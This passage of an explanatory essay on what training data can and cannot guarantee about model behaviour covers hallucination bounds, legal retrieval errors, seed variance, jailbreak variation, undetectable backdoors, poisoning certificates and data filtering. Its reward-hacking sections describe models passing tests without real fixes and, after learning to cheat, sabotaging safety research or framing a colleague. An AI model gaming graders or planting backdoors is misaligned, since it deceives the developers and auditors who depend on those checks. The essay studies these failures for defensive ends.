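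Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions whose answers follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let N be the number of training examples, and let the singleton rate sr be the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. Let E_c be the set of wrong answers to a question c. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where the minimum is over all questions, and δ is defined as before but with probabilities that depend on the question.

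Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the data appear only once. The formula subtracts about 0.5 percentage points because each question has 364 wrong answers, and about another 0.5 if the data has a billion birthday statements. A calibrated model must then get at least 19% of birthday questions wrong, which the paper rounds to 20%. With a million statements the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7%, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. These minimums apply only if questions are asked as often as they appear in the data, so a celebrity's birthday counts more toward the error rate than a stranger's.

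A model could memorise every singleton and still be consistent with the theorem, erring only on birthdays it never saw, whose frequency the singletons estimate. In practice, though, seeing a fact once often isn't enough to learn it, and no other birthday helps a model work out a date that appears in a single obituary. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, describe such facts as ones in which the model has low confidence and which are hard to distinguish from plausible errors.

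Miao and Kearns tested the theory by training very simple language models on true statements about films, changing only how often each statement appeared. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from almost none to about 50%. The final rate is below the singleton rate, but the models also became less calibrated as singletons increased, which lowers the minimum rate of false statements that the theory predicts.

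Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, repetition at the end increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8 to 10%. They warn that a model may also bring up the repeated facts too often. Still, two datasets can contain the same true statements and produce models that make different numbers of false ones. A fact-checker would approve both datasets, and the common practice of deleting duplicates could make the output less accurate.

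Some errors are unrelated to rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes text in chunks rather than letters. A related model that spelled the word out first got the right answer. Models also invent references to books and articles, although most publications appear in the data several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database.

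### Saying "I don't know"

The bound applies only when δ is small. In the birthday example, a model that never mentioned the 200 missing people would make no errors. All its statements would be in T, compared with 80% of the training distribution, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would no longer imply any errors. Kalai and colleagues describe an equally simple model that avoids hallucination by combining a database of answers with a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

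Pretraining discourages this solution because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. If δ isn't zero, making the statements in T slightly more or less likely would improve the training score. The bound therefore applies to base models, before further training changes their behaviour.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining data doesn't solve the problem either. A calibrated model would say "I don't know" about as often as the people who wrote the data, but the facts it lacks are different from the ones they lacked.

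Later training can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance is better than abstaining. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

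| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

Their remedy is to deduct L points for a wrong answer and state the penalty in the question. A model with probability q of being right gains from answering if q − (1 − q)L is positive, which means

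q > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of three points, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested this scoring on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple method for reducing errors, in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who wanted to top a leaderboard would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering. The researchers didn't train models with the new scoring, so its effect on training is untested.

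### Giving the model vetted documents

A developer can also supply facts when someone asks the model a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Legal research companies have unusually good collections of real judgments and statutes for this. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* on products available in 2024. They wrote or collected just over 200 legal questions, registered them in advance and reviewed the answers by hand. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. All three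 hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no documents to consult.

Westlaw's higher rate may be partly due to its longer answers, since a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false claim or wrongly presents a source as supporting a claim. This covers several different failures:

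- The claim is false and no source contains it. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.
- The claim is true but the source is wrong. Magesh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.
- The source is relevant but the model misreads it. Lexis+ AI presented a legal rule as still valid and cited the very case that had overturned it, an example repeated in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

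Checking that every document is genuine prevents none of these. A genuine document can also become out of date. Lexis+ AI gave an outdated standard for abortion law and cited a real case that no court had overturned. But that case relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

### Newer systems

LexisNexis and Westlaw have since released new products, so the 2024 error rates are out of date. In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI found that legal and general AI tools matched or outperformed lawyers in legal research accuracy, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). However, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing from the test. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief that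 a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), though one case is little evidence of how common such errors are.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight research systems, built from two search methods and four language models, on questions about the European Union's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support.

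The best system used GPT-5, by then no longer OpenAI's newest model. 1.5% of its claims about data protection failed the check, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20% of the answers contained at least one failed claim. Das and colleagues also counted contradicted claims separately. For several systems, the number of bad answers by this count was higher than by the broader count, which also included unsupported claims. That shouldn't be possible if both counts used the same comparison, so the split between unsupported and contradicted claims is hard to trust.

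These tests mostly use questions that can be answered from the documents. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what happens when the right source is missing. The task in each of its 5,314 questions was to identify which of several real rulings a passage from a court opinion was citing. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right ruling with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

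Six language models still picked a ruling in 38 to 86% of those cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate and the much older GPT-4o-mini the highest. Demir used inexpensive models with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might do better. A model called Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong ruling in 30% of cases. But it abstained on 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, while the six language models did so on fewer than 8%. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a model of this kind agreed halved its wrong citations but sent more questions to a person.

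Lawyers make the same kind of mistake when they rely on AI. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real authority for something it didn't support.

### What vetting for truth improves

Removing false statements from training data prevents some errors. Base models repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories from their data, and Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to exceed their lower bound when the data contains falsehoods. Vetting should help most with popular falsehoods, because a model can learn a false claim repeated on thousands of pages as easily as it learns the name of a capital city.

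The method of vetting matters too. A fact-checker who deleted every statement without a second source would remove many singletons and so lower the singleton rate. But users would still ask about the deleted facts, and the model could not have learned them.

Vetted reference documents reduce errors further and make the remaining ones easier to check. A lawyer can compare a claim with the judgment it cites instead of searching all of case law. But somebody still has to read that judgment, and Magesh and colleagues warn that errors with real citations may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A lawyer who looks up the citation and finds a real case may assume that it supports the claim.

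## What besides the training data decides how a model behaves?

In the training equation f = T(D, L, A, r), the model f depends on the data D, the objective L, the procedure A and the random choices r. Researchers can measure how much the last three matter by keeping D fixed, changing L, A or r, and comparing the resulting models.

### The same data, a hundred times

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in two random choices, the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On ordinary held-out examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on the label for 93.1% of the examples on average.

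A model can do well on that test by assuming that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. So the researchers also tried pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the assumption fails. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. All 100 models were trained on the same data, so nobody could have identified the best or worst of them by auditing that data.

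The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models whose expected loss on new inputs like those in its training data is close to the lowest achievable. Training and ordinary testing provide no basis for choosing between these models, so the developer gets one of them by chance, and they may behave very differently on other kinds of input.

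Underspecification is a different fault from a spurious correlation. In the bird photographs, the background was a better clue than the shape, so nearly every run would learn to use the background. In an underspecified pipeline, a model that follows the right rule scores as well as the others, so some runs may find that rule. D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained several models with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices) and gave them stress tests. These tests compared subgroups, used data from a different source, or changed one detail of an input to see whether the output changed. The researchers found large differences between seeds in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

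### Newer language models

Later experiments show effects similar to those in BERT, which is a small model by current standards. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. For example, "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" Every question in the training data fits both the English rule, which is to move the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler rule, which is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules produce different questions from a sentence like "My unicorn that can swim does move". On such sentences, most of the six-layer models got everything right and some got everything wrong.

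More data or a larger model can reduce the role of luck. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the top layer of a small Qwen model with random weights and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some of the 80 runs learned to give valid answers and others scored close to zero. This split was not visible in the training loss. With more questions, or with a model three times as large, every run learned the answer format.

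van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found average scores quite stable. They compared 50 full pretraining runs, ten for each of five sizes of model up to 410 million parameters, and only two runs had unusual accuracy for their size. But models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a kappa of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A stable average therefore doesn't mean that a second run would make the same mistakes.

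The same is true of safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then ran the same safety training on each model with two different seeds, producing 150 models. They tried 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, on every model and compared which jailbreaks worked on each.

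| What two models had in common, besides safety training | Correlation between the jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A model's pretraining data is therefore a poor guide to which jailbreaks will work on it. Among pairs of models trained on the same data in separate runs, only 27% shared the same most effective attack template out of 91. The data is a better guide to how many jailbreaks will work, since the choice of dataset accounted for roughly half of the variation in the overall success rate. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own attack testing, even if the data hasn't changed. Their models have at most a billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the comparison on large ones.

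The random seed used in fine-tuning can also affect how a model behaves. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. Every fine-tuned model in that study was substantially more harmful than before, so in this case the seed affected only the size of the change. Similarly, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one harmful dataset in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no run that fitted the data equally well and was clearly better aligned.

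Random variation of this size can still mislead anyone comparing models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores varied between seeds about twice as much as expected from the test's usual error bar. Domingues and colleagues found large differences in how eight models responded to the same harmful data, but they trained each combination only once, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

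### The order of the examples

The seed sets, among other things, the order in which the model trains on its data, and a developer can also choose that order. Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that someone can greatly reduce a model's accuracy by changing only the order of its training examples.

The order of the training data can also help. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), language models did better when trained on the same text in order of difficulty than in shuffled order. The effect may be small for large models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models went through the same broad phases of learning under different orderings, and that differences in stability were smaller in larger models.

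### Tampering with the random choices

Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank supplies the data and specifies the algorithm, and the company uses both exactly as agreed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that the company can still plant a backdoor in some kinds of model by tampering only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

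The company ends up with a classifier h and a secret key. Given the key and any application x, it can quickly compute a slightly different application x′ that gets the opposite decision:

h(x′) = −h(x)

where 1 means approve and −1 means reject. The change could be as small as the last digits of the loan amount. The theorem also says that no efficient algorithm can tell h from an honestly trained classifier, even with access to all its weights, the training data and the random numbers.

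The proof covers two kinds of model, each with its own assumption about which mathematical problems are hard:

- Random Fourier features, a method that passes each input through a fixed set of random wave functions and trains a simple classifier on the results. Here the proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case.
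- Networks with one hidden layer of random units. Here it assumes that sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, is hard.

Neither resembles a modern language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods have the same weakness. But for the two kinds they cover, reading the data can't reveal the backdoor, because the data hasn't been tampered with. No efficient test of the model can reveal it either, since such a test would also distinguish h from an honestly trained classifier.

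The bank could instead supply the random numbers itself, or have several parties generate them jointly, and require a proof that the company followed the algorithm. Such proofs are expensive, and they don't help a bank that hires the company for its expertise, because then the company chooses the algorithm too. The bank could also add random noise to each application before classifying it, but it would have to know roughly how large a change triggers the backdoor.

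### What an auditor can see before reinforcement learning starts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training data, so an auditor can inspect only some of the ingredients in advance.

| Available before training | Available only once training is under way |
|---|---|
| The tasks | The model's attempts at them |
| The environments, meaning the files, programs and tools the model works with | What the model did in each environment |
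| The graders that score attempts | The scores |
| The starting model, the code and the settings | Which attempts the training reinforced |

In reinforcement learning, the grader matters as much as the tasks. Wang and colleagues had misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on wrong answers. They also trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, using one grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones. Training with the second grader made the models broadly misaligned, even though it gave them only scores and no bad text to copy.

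Few developers would choose such a grader, but an ordinary one can reward bad work by mistake. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) studied programming tasks that count a bug as fixed if the new code passes a set of tests. Rajan asked language models to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, then ran that code and the correct fix to confirm that they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, so a better model may be able to exploit a grader that a weaker one could not.

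Rajan also examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests and become training data for an open coding model. A language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. One of these fixes detected the random numbers in the test and returned answers from a prepared table. No person checked the model's judgements, though a second model agreed with nearly all of them.

Reward hacking is when a model earns a reward without doing what the developer wanted. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's developers looked for ways a model could do this before training. They had a "hack agent" attack their training environments, fixed the weaknesses it found, and repeated this until it found no more. This is sensible, but the model being trained may still find a weakness the hack agent missed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that the problem comes from training capable models on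 imperfect measures of success, so better training settings alone may not solve it.

### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and included hints in the prompt about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run.

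Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. In one test, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Misalignment did not rise in this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat. In some runs, whether the model discovered the cheats was apparently a matter of chance, so the same tasks and grader could produce either kind of model.

The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was inoculation prompting, which Clarke and colleagues also tested on cheating examples. Jose and Stastny told the model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that never cheated. Fixing the tests so that the model could not exploit them also worked.

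Not every study has found that inoculation helps. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found no measurable benefit in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication from the UK AI Security Institute. They accept that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem through the data. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Someone who read the documents, or asked the model about cheating, would have expected it to be less misaligned.

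### Tracing a behaviour to the attempts that taught it

After training, an auditor can try to find which of the model's attempts during reinforcement learning caused a behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) built a test called BehaviorTrace, using a behaviour whose cause was known. Nautiyal first showed a small Qwen model a few examples linking the made-up words "frobnitz" and "QZXBT". Then, early in reinforcement learning, some of the model's attempts earned a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". In closely matched runs, retraining without the attempts that earned the bonus made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other attempts had no effect.

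Standard attribution methods seemed to work, ranking the boosted attempts highly over four times as often as chance. But a ranking by the size of each training step, which ignored the behaviour entirely, did as well or better in two of three runs. The reason lies in the training method, group relative policy optimization. The model tries each task several times, and each attempt gets a weight

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

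If one attempt out of four succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the successful attempt has a weight of about 1.73. If three succeed, each successful attempt has a weight of 0.58. If all four succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The bonus led to larger steps by creating reward differences within groups, so the methods were mostly detecting the steps at which the model had learned anything. Among those steps, they did no better than chance at finding the boosted attempts.

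An attempt's weight depends on the other attempts in its group, so the same text can have a large effect or none. This also means an auditor can't judge an attempt's effect by reading that attempt alone.

When Nautiyal scored attempts individually, the method that worked in one run failed in another, and a new sample from the same model could reverse the result. The behaviour appeared in 100, 40 and 70% of test answers in three runs with identical settings. Nautiyal tested one small model and one artificial behaviour, so attribution may work better elsewhere. More promisingly, the gradient for just the word "QZXBT", rather than the whole answer, pointed in the expected direction in all three runs.

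The training logs contained only hashes of the attempts, and nobody can recover a text from its hash, so Nautiyal had to generate new attempts to study.

### Reading the attempts

At each step of reinforcement learning, the current model outputs attempts at a task, and training uses them to produce the next model. Someone who reads these attempts is therefore checking the model's outputs during training, although the same texts also count as training data.

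A developer who notices a model cheating during training can fix the environment before the cheating spreads, instead of discovering it in the finished model.

Checking the attempts a model makes during training also has the usual limits of checking outputs. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training a model to work in teams of agents, the average attempt lasted 1.3 hours at the start of training and 2.5 hours by the end, far too much for people to read in full. The attempts also come from earlier versions of the model working on training tasks, so they don't show how the final version will treat a different request.

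### Auditing the code, seeds and graders too

An audit can cover more than the training data, so a defender of input auditing could answer these problems by widening the audit. An auditor could read a grader's code and might find that a program can pass by ending early. An auditor could also supply the random numbers, which would stop the loan company from choosing them. These checks are worth making, but running a model against a grader, as Rajan and Xiaomi did, also involves checking its outputs.

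If training were exactly reproducible, D, L, A and r would together determine the finished model completely. If the audit covered all four, an outsider could repeat the training and confirm that the developer had declared everything. Researchers could also remove one example, retrain, and know that the removal caused any change they saw, although the effect might differ with another seed.

Reproducible training requires controlling how the processors carry out calculations, as well as recording the seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same seed, data and starting weights. The jailbreaks that worked on the new models were only slightly more similar to those that worked on the original than the ones that worked on models from a different seed. Two repeats on the researchers' own hardware and software also differed from each other, because graphics processors don't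 always carry out the same calculation in the same way.

Even when everything that goes into training is known, the only general way to find out what a large model does is to train it and run it. If McCoy and colleagues had made their training perfectly reproducible, the BERT model that scored 0% on the doctor and lawyer examples would have scored 0% every time they retrained it, but its seed would have looked no different from the other 99.

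## Which guarantees about training data carry over to outputs?

Some facts about a model's outputs can be established from its training data without running the model. Suppose Ana's bank password is twelve random characters and nothing in the data depends on it. Unless somebody supplies the password later, no model trained on that data can produce it except by a lucky guess, whatever the training objective, procedure or random seed. Testing can't establish this, because a tester can try only some of the prompts that might draw the password out.

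Input auditing works best for claims like this one, about what the data cannot have contributed. Showing that the outputs are right requires other evidence. For example, knowing that her password is absent from the training data doesn't help Ana decide whether to trust the model's advice about her pension.

Few facts are as unrelated to the rest of the data as a random password, and real datasets usually contain some private details and perhaps some poisoned examples. Researchers have therefore looked for training procedures that limit how much any small part of the data can change the model.

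### Differential privacy

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only D contains Ana's record. A training procedure T with random choices is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε and δ are small, training produces almost the same range of models whether or not Ana's record is there. The guarantee belongs to the procedure and holds for any data, so an auditor checks it by examining the training code and the calculation of ε, not by reading records.

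The usual procedure changes each step of ordinary training. It shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no example can move the weights far, and then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

Nothing that people later do with the model can weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't use Ana's record again. Let g be any such use, for example asking the model a question or fine-tuning it on other data, and let R be a set of possible results. If S is the set of models for which g gives a result in R, then

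Pr[g(T(D)) ∈ R] = Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(T(D′)) ∈ R] + δ

If g involves randomness, the inequality holds for each possible random outcome, so it also holds on average. The guarantee covers every prompt, including any clever one that a tester has missed.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters, pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ is about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, if the model would have a one-in-a-million chance of giving some answer without a particular passage in its training data, including the passage can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, ignoring δ. Similarly, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that the passage was in the data can become at most about 88% sure, however closely they study the model. If they start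 at 1%, they can reach about 7%.

The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies together, the factor e² becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is almost no limit. A secret that Ana repeated in dozens of emails would have little formal protection.

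The researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some. But VaultGemma answered only 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test where a non-private Gemma model of the same size scored 40%. Overall, it performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier.

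Differentially private training can also make a model's outputs less factually accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write some of them from their titles. On 124 articles about recent AI topics, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before any fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for these articles, though a smaller drop for science articles was significant.

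Some loss is unavoidable because differential privacy, by definition, prevents a model from learning well a fact that appears in only one record. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. In its articles, the model often wrote something false in place of the facts it hadn't learned instead of leaving them out, perhaps because the noise in training spreads probability over more possible words.

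### Votes that a few examples cannot change

Limiting the influence of a few examples also gives a defence against poisoning. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed training many models on separate parts of the data:

1. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into. The hash depends only on the example itself, so adding new examples can't move the others around.
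2. The developer trains one model on each part, with the order of examples and the seed fixed.
3. The models vote on each new input, and the most popular answer wins.

Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, with 150 voting for "bird", 60 for "aeroplane" and 40 spread over other answers. Inserting or removing one training example changes only one model's part of the data, so it can change at most one vote. The attacker does best by moving that vote from "bird" to "aeroplane", which narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 45 such changes, each answer has 105 votes. A fixed rule breaks ties, so the answer withstands any 45 insertions or removals if the rule favours "bird", and 44 if it doesn't. Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an insertion, so the attacker could alter 22 examples without changing the answer.

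If no more than 44 poisoned examples got into the data, the answer is the same as the ensemble would have given without them. The auditor doesn't have to find the poisoned examples or know what they look like. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without the poison.

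The vote count certifies that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. If 250 models were trained on separate parts of the Waterbirds dataset, where 95% of waterbirds appear on water, each part would have roughly the same imbalance, so all 250 models might call a duck on a lawn a landbird. That unanimous but mistaken vote would get the largest certificate available, 124 or 125 examples.

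The method also lowers accuracy, because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals against which at least half the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or removals withstood |
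|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none, as over half the answers were wrong |

On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, 1,200 models reached 95.9% accuracy and withstood 448 changes to the training data. Results are also better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and a small share of the labels. With the labels split into 1,000 parts, the CIFAR-10 vote withstood 392 changed labels at 89% accuracy.

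It may not be possible to defend against general poisoning much better than partition and vote does. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) holds that if an accurate answer needs at least n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is right, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of this limit when the learning method needs as few examples as possible. The constant can still be improved. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets larger certificates against label changes from fewer parts by calculating how easily bad labels could change each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. So far, the exact calculation works only for sufficiently wide neural networks.

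### Certificates for generated text

A language model's answer is a long sequence of tokens, and changing an early token affects all the later ones. Many changes are harmless, though. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies two properties. An answer is stable if a given amount of poisoned training data can't change any of its tokens, and valid if that amount can't turn it into a particular harmful answer.

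The largest experiment split 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a wrong tool of the attacker's choice, close to the theoretical maximum of 250. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning, so about a third of its choices were wrong even without poisoned data.

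One graphics card took 150 seconds to run all 500 models in turn, versus 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require just as much computation. The certificate also covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining data could affect every vote. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a simple backdoor during pretraining.

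Certificates for ordinary conversation are much weaker. With 20 models trained on preference data, the basic method could guarantee only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token on average against nine. Guarantees against a specified harmful reply lasted longer, for 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens with nine examples.

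These are worst-case figures, and the ensembles did better against a real attack. When Ghitu and Wicker manipulated a tenth of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models and less than 6% of the time on every ensemble. But that result comes from testing outputs, so it is weaker evidence than a proof.

### Removing knowledge from pretraining data

Neither method stops a model from learning something explained in thousands of documents, such as how to culture a dangerous virus. A developer can try to remove those documents before pretraining, and there is fairly good evidence that this works.

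For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter searched each document for terms from a list. The strictest version discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining data. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the term search had flagged.

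The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tried a version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

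Filtering also held up when the researchers tried to undo it. They fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to quickly undo one of these safeguards, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

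But the filtered models could use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well because they could still read and use facts that had been filtered out of their training data. An agent with a search engine could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking helped when the passage was in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

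They also tried adding documents with false information about the subject, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to retrain. But fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

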